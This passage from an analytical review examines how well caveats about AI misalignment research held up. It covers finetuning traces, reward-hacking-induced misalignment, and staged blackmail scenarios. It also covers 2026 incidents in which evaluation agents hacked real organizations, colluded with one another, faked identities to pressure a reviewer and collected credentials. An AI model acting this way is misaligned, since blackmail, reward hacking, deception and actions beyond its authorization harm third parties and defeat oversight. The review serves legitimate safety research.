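Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested something much closer to that explanation in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Researchers usually make model organisms by narrow finetuning, which means training on examples that all share a theme. Minder and colleagues asked whether this leaves traces that broader training wouldn't.

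The study examined 33 model organisms built on seven open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad rules for baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and six played a game in which they had to hide a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers.

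For each organism, they fed the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text to the original model and the finetuned one. They subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's at the first five tokens (words or parts of words) and averaged the result over all the texts. To interpret this average difference, they translated it into the words it most resembled. They also added an enlarged version of it to the finetuned model's activations while the model was writing. When they did this to the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cozy cat coffee.

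To avoid relying on their own impressions, they gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of each organism's training. With the readings and five test prompts, the agent identified at least the broad objective for 91% of the organisms. Without the readings, it did so for 39%, even with 50 test prompts.

Ordinary chat training, by contrast, left little or no trace of this kind. Finetuning on a moderately broad subject left weaker but still partly detectable traces. The traces of narrow finetuning were strong enough to show up even when the researchers compared an organism with the model from before chat training, where the difference also included everything learned from chat training.

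Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its errors by always treating words about cake as more likely. When they removed the trace from three models, all three got worse at predicting the finetuning documents, and two got better at predicting unrelated text.

They then mixed ordinary web text into the training data for some of the false-fact organisms. Adding one web text for every ten finetuning documents reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the core topic. Some models, particularly a small Llama model, also absorbed the false facts less thoroughly, so part of the drop in detection could be because there was less to detect. But absorption fell much less in the other models, so this is unlikely to explain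 most of the drop in detection.

The mixing experiment changes the suspected feature, and the result changes as predicted, so the claim that artificial training makes a model's secrets too easy to find was correct for this kind of detection. The experiment doesn't settle whether the claim also holds for Anthropic's probe, because none of the 33 model organisms was a sleeper agent, and the traces revealed the topic of a model's training rather than whether the model was about to do harm. A probe for imminent misbehaviour might still work after mixing that hides the topic.

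Narrowness could also have affected the earlier finding that hidden habits survive safety training, but it isn't obvious how. A heavily trained habit might be harder to remove than one a model picked up incidentally, or it might be easier because it is more separate from everything else the model does.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when training model organisms, as long as the organism still learns the intended behaviour. They aren't sure that this would make the organisms realistic, because narrow training may leave other marks that nobody has looked for.

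### Misbehaviour that nobody trained in directly

A model could also become harmful as a side effect of ordinary training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) studied this. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers taught a pretrained model about such hacks, either through synthetic documents or its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training.

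The model learned to cheat, as expected. More surprisingly, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage when working on code, although the training had rewarded none of these behaviours.

The setup was still artificial in that the researchers had told the model about the hacks and had selected tasks on which the hacks would work. Both choices make cheating more common than in normal training, and the wider misbehaviour might not appear if the model cheated less.

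In this experiment, safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Nobody had deliberately trained it to do so, which suggests that the persistence reported in *Sleeper Agents* does not depend entirely on deliberate insertion. More varied safety training was effective, however, so misbehaviour that arises without being induced seems easier to remove. The caveat about insertion was therefore partly wrong as a predictor of whether the persistence result would fail to transfer, although it was right about the detection result.

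OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) provides evidence from training in which nobody had taught the model to cheat. In July, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible and found that complex attempts to cheat had become more common during one training run. The training had then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to what the model did later.

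A model can learn to cheat in real training without being given the idea, so cheating itself transfers despite the caveat about supplied knowledge. That conclusion doesn't extend to the wider turn towards malice. According to OpenAI, a main reason for the break-in was that agents were trying to cheat on their tasks. Some agents refused to join in, and others objected to particular tactics. This looks like determined cheating that led to serious harm, which is narrower than what MacDiarmid and colleagues found.

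Another of their results may help explain the difference. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. If the wider misbehaviour depends on how training presents the cheating, it could vary considerably between companies, and the OpenAI incident can't show whether it would appear elsewhere.

### A staged dilemma and its caveats

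Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, published in June 2025, involved no harmful training. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking confidential documents when those seemed the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their assigned goal. Telling the models not to do such things made these acts less common but did not eliminate them.

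The researchers cautioned that they had deliberately closed off the harmless options, so the model had to choose between failure and harm, while real situations usually offer more alternatives. They also noted that they had put the important facts close together, which may have made blackmail stand out more than usual or suggested to the model that it was supposed to use what it had read. Both features would make the results too alarming. Anthropic added that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

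The other main caveat was that models might suspect a test, which could bias the results either way. A model might behave better in order to look good under observation, or it might do harm because it takes the scenario for a story in which harm seems expected. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This suggests that suspicion made the model behave better. However, the researchers hadn't controlled what the model believed, so something else could have influenced both its belief and its behaviour.

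METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the most capable models inside four AI companies in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR put little weight on synthetic demonstrations of misalignment and looked instead at what agents had done while doing other work.

### The incidents disclosed in July and August 2026

Three organizations then disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions against real targets during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Nobody had designed the tests to find out whether the agents would misbehave.

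The OpenAI incident was the largest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. As far as the investigators could tell, this model was not a model organism built to show dangerous tendencies.

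After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open.

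The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found its own case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

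Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included an unsanctioned action. Anthropic's 6 runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. The two rates measure very different things, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, while Anthropic was searching a large archive for runs in which a model might have obtained access by mistake. Neither rate can be compared with the 2025 blackmail figures or used to estimate how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

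The incidents shared some of the staged study's artificial features and lacked others:

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers wanted to provoke misbehaviour | No | No | No |
| The intended solution was, or seemed, out of reach | Usually | In at least two of three incidents | In some runs |
| The model thought its targets were pretend | Generally not | For most of each run | Unclear |
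| The usual public safeguards were off or reduced | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Whether harm was the only way to succeed

In 2025, the researchers closed off the harmless options on purpose, and in 2026 something similar happened by accident. OpenAI found that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues likewise found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually ones with impossible tasks.

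Most of the OpenAI evidence therefore can't show that the caveat was unwarranted, because the artificial feature was still present. If anything, it supports the mechanism, since removing the honest route to success seems to push agents towards worse ones, much as the staged dilemma did.

However, impossible tasks also occur in real work. People ask software agents to fix bugs that the agents can't fix or to find files that don't exist. The lack of a good option in the 2025 study may have been less contrived than how neatly the story supplied a bad one.

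AISI provides a better test. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But AISI reports that the agent also took unsanctioned action in other runs, where it had what it needed to solve the task as intended, so the behaviour recurred without the artificial feature. The sample is very small, and a solvable task can still seem hopeless to an agent that has failed at it for hours. Even so, these runs are the best evidence that this caveat is at least partly a false alarm.

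METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intentions, and excludes evaluations designed to elicit misbehaviour. METR believes most of the 24 cases it took from public documents happened in real use. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every one of them.

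This collection can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR chose the cases from its own tests for their interest, and 21 of the 24 public cases come from documents by one company, Anthropic. That share may reflect what companies publish more than whose models misbehave. But the collection shows that agents exceed their authority and mislead people without anyone staging a dilemma, and METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely did both.

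The caveat about conspicuous facts also looks weaker. The agents looked for weaknesses themselves, and AISI's agent researched the people responsible for the project. Nobody had planted a secret about Hugging Face or the software reviewer for them to find. The models could find opportunities for harm without a researcher pointing them out, at least in hacking, where finding weaknesses was the assignment.

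### What the models believed about the test

Anthropic's three incidents involved three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and carried on. Mythos 5 considered early in its run that it might be on the real internet, which it reasoned would make its plan unacceptable. But it then convinced itself that everything was still a simulation and went ahead. An internal research model assumed at first that its targets were simulated, but stopped when it concluded that one of them was real.

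Mythos 5 behaved in the opposite way to what the 2025 figures suggest. Claude Opus 4 was much less likely to blackmail when it said it was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 no longer had a reason to stop once it believed it was in a test.

A plausible explanation is that a model can interpret "this is a test" in two ways. It may believe that somebody is judging its behaviour, which gives it a reason to behave well. It may also believe that nothing it does will affect anyone, which removes a reason not to cause harm. A staged blackmail scenario probably suggests the first belief more strongly, because the model can guess what is being tested. A hacking exercise suggests the second, because the model has been told to break into systems. Researchers would have to vary the two beliefs separately to learn which way suspicion biases an experiment.

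The OpenAI incident already partly separates them. The agents knew they were in an evaluation, since they put a lot of effort into trying to satisfy its automated scorer. They also generally understood that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realized the attack was unethical. A belief that the target was pretend might excuse Mythos 5, but it can't excuse these agents. If the 2025 caveat implied that models cause harm mainly because they think the harm isn't real, this incident counts against it.

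Opus 4.7 is a harder case. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic attributes the model's persistence in general to that assumption, but describes such reasoning in only those two runs. Anthropic also notes that these are isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, so the newest model's better behaviour is only weak evidence that models are improving. AISI's evidence on what its agents believed is mixed, and it published before finishing its analysis.

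The warning about models suspecting a test identified a difference that matters, but this suspicion can make an experiment look either too safe or too dangerous, depending on what the model thinks the test is for. Future lists would be more useful if their authors stated which belief about the test's purpose they had in mind.

### What has not recurred

The blackmail scenario attracted attention mainly because the model seemed to be protecting itself. The three disclosures include no such behaviour. Anthropic saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and AISI's agent deceived people to finish its assignment. OpenAI's agents started collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which is closer to seeking power, but the group's purpose was still to get a passing score on the test.

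METR made a similar distinction in June 2026, before these incidents became public. Agents routinely overreached on hard tasks, but METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

The absence of blackmail in ordinary work is only weak support for the caveat that the 2025 scenarios were contrived, because an agent that writes code has rarely both learned that someone is about to shut it down and found the means to prevent it. METR also depends largely on what companies publish, and cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. The caveats about staging look largely like false alarms for harm in the service of an assigned task, but they remain untested for self-preservation.

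In the OpenAI incident, hundreds of agents also influenced one another, whereas the model in the staged dilemma decided alone. None of the caveats discussed here covers this difference. One agent that had paused over whether an attack was authorized went ahead after another agent told it to, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the agents active on the shared channel during the main attack quickly joined it. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized cooperation came from training the models to work together on shared tasks. Testing models one at a time would underestimate this risk, so the difference is a reasonable candidate for a miss.

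### The incidents as stand-ins for public use

The 2026 incidents are more realistic than a staged dilemma, but they still differ from ordinary use. All three occurred in tests of hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and some of OpenAI's agents had budgets large enough to run for days. AISI says that its choices in designing the evaluation enabled the behaviour to some degree, and that it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

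OpenAI has measured part of this difference. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how readily a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on the same hacking benchmark. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. As a hypothetical example, if a model misbehaved in 10% of test runs without that setup, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 1,000 cases in a million runs. The evaluation covers only the kind of task that caused the original incident, so the production setup could give much more or much less protection on other work.
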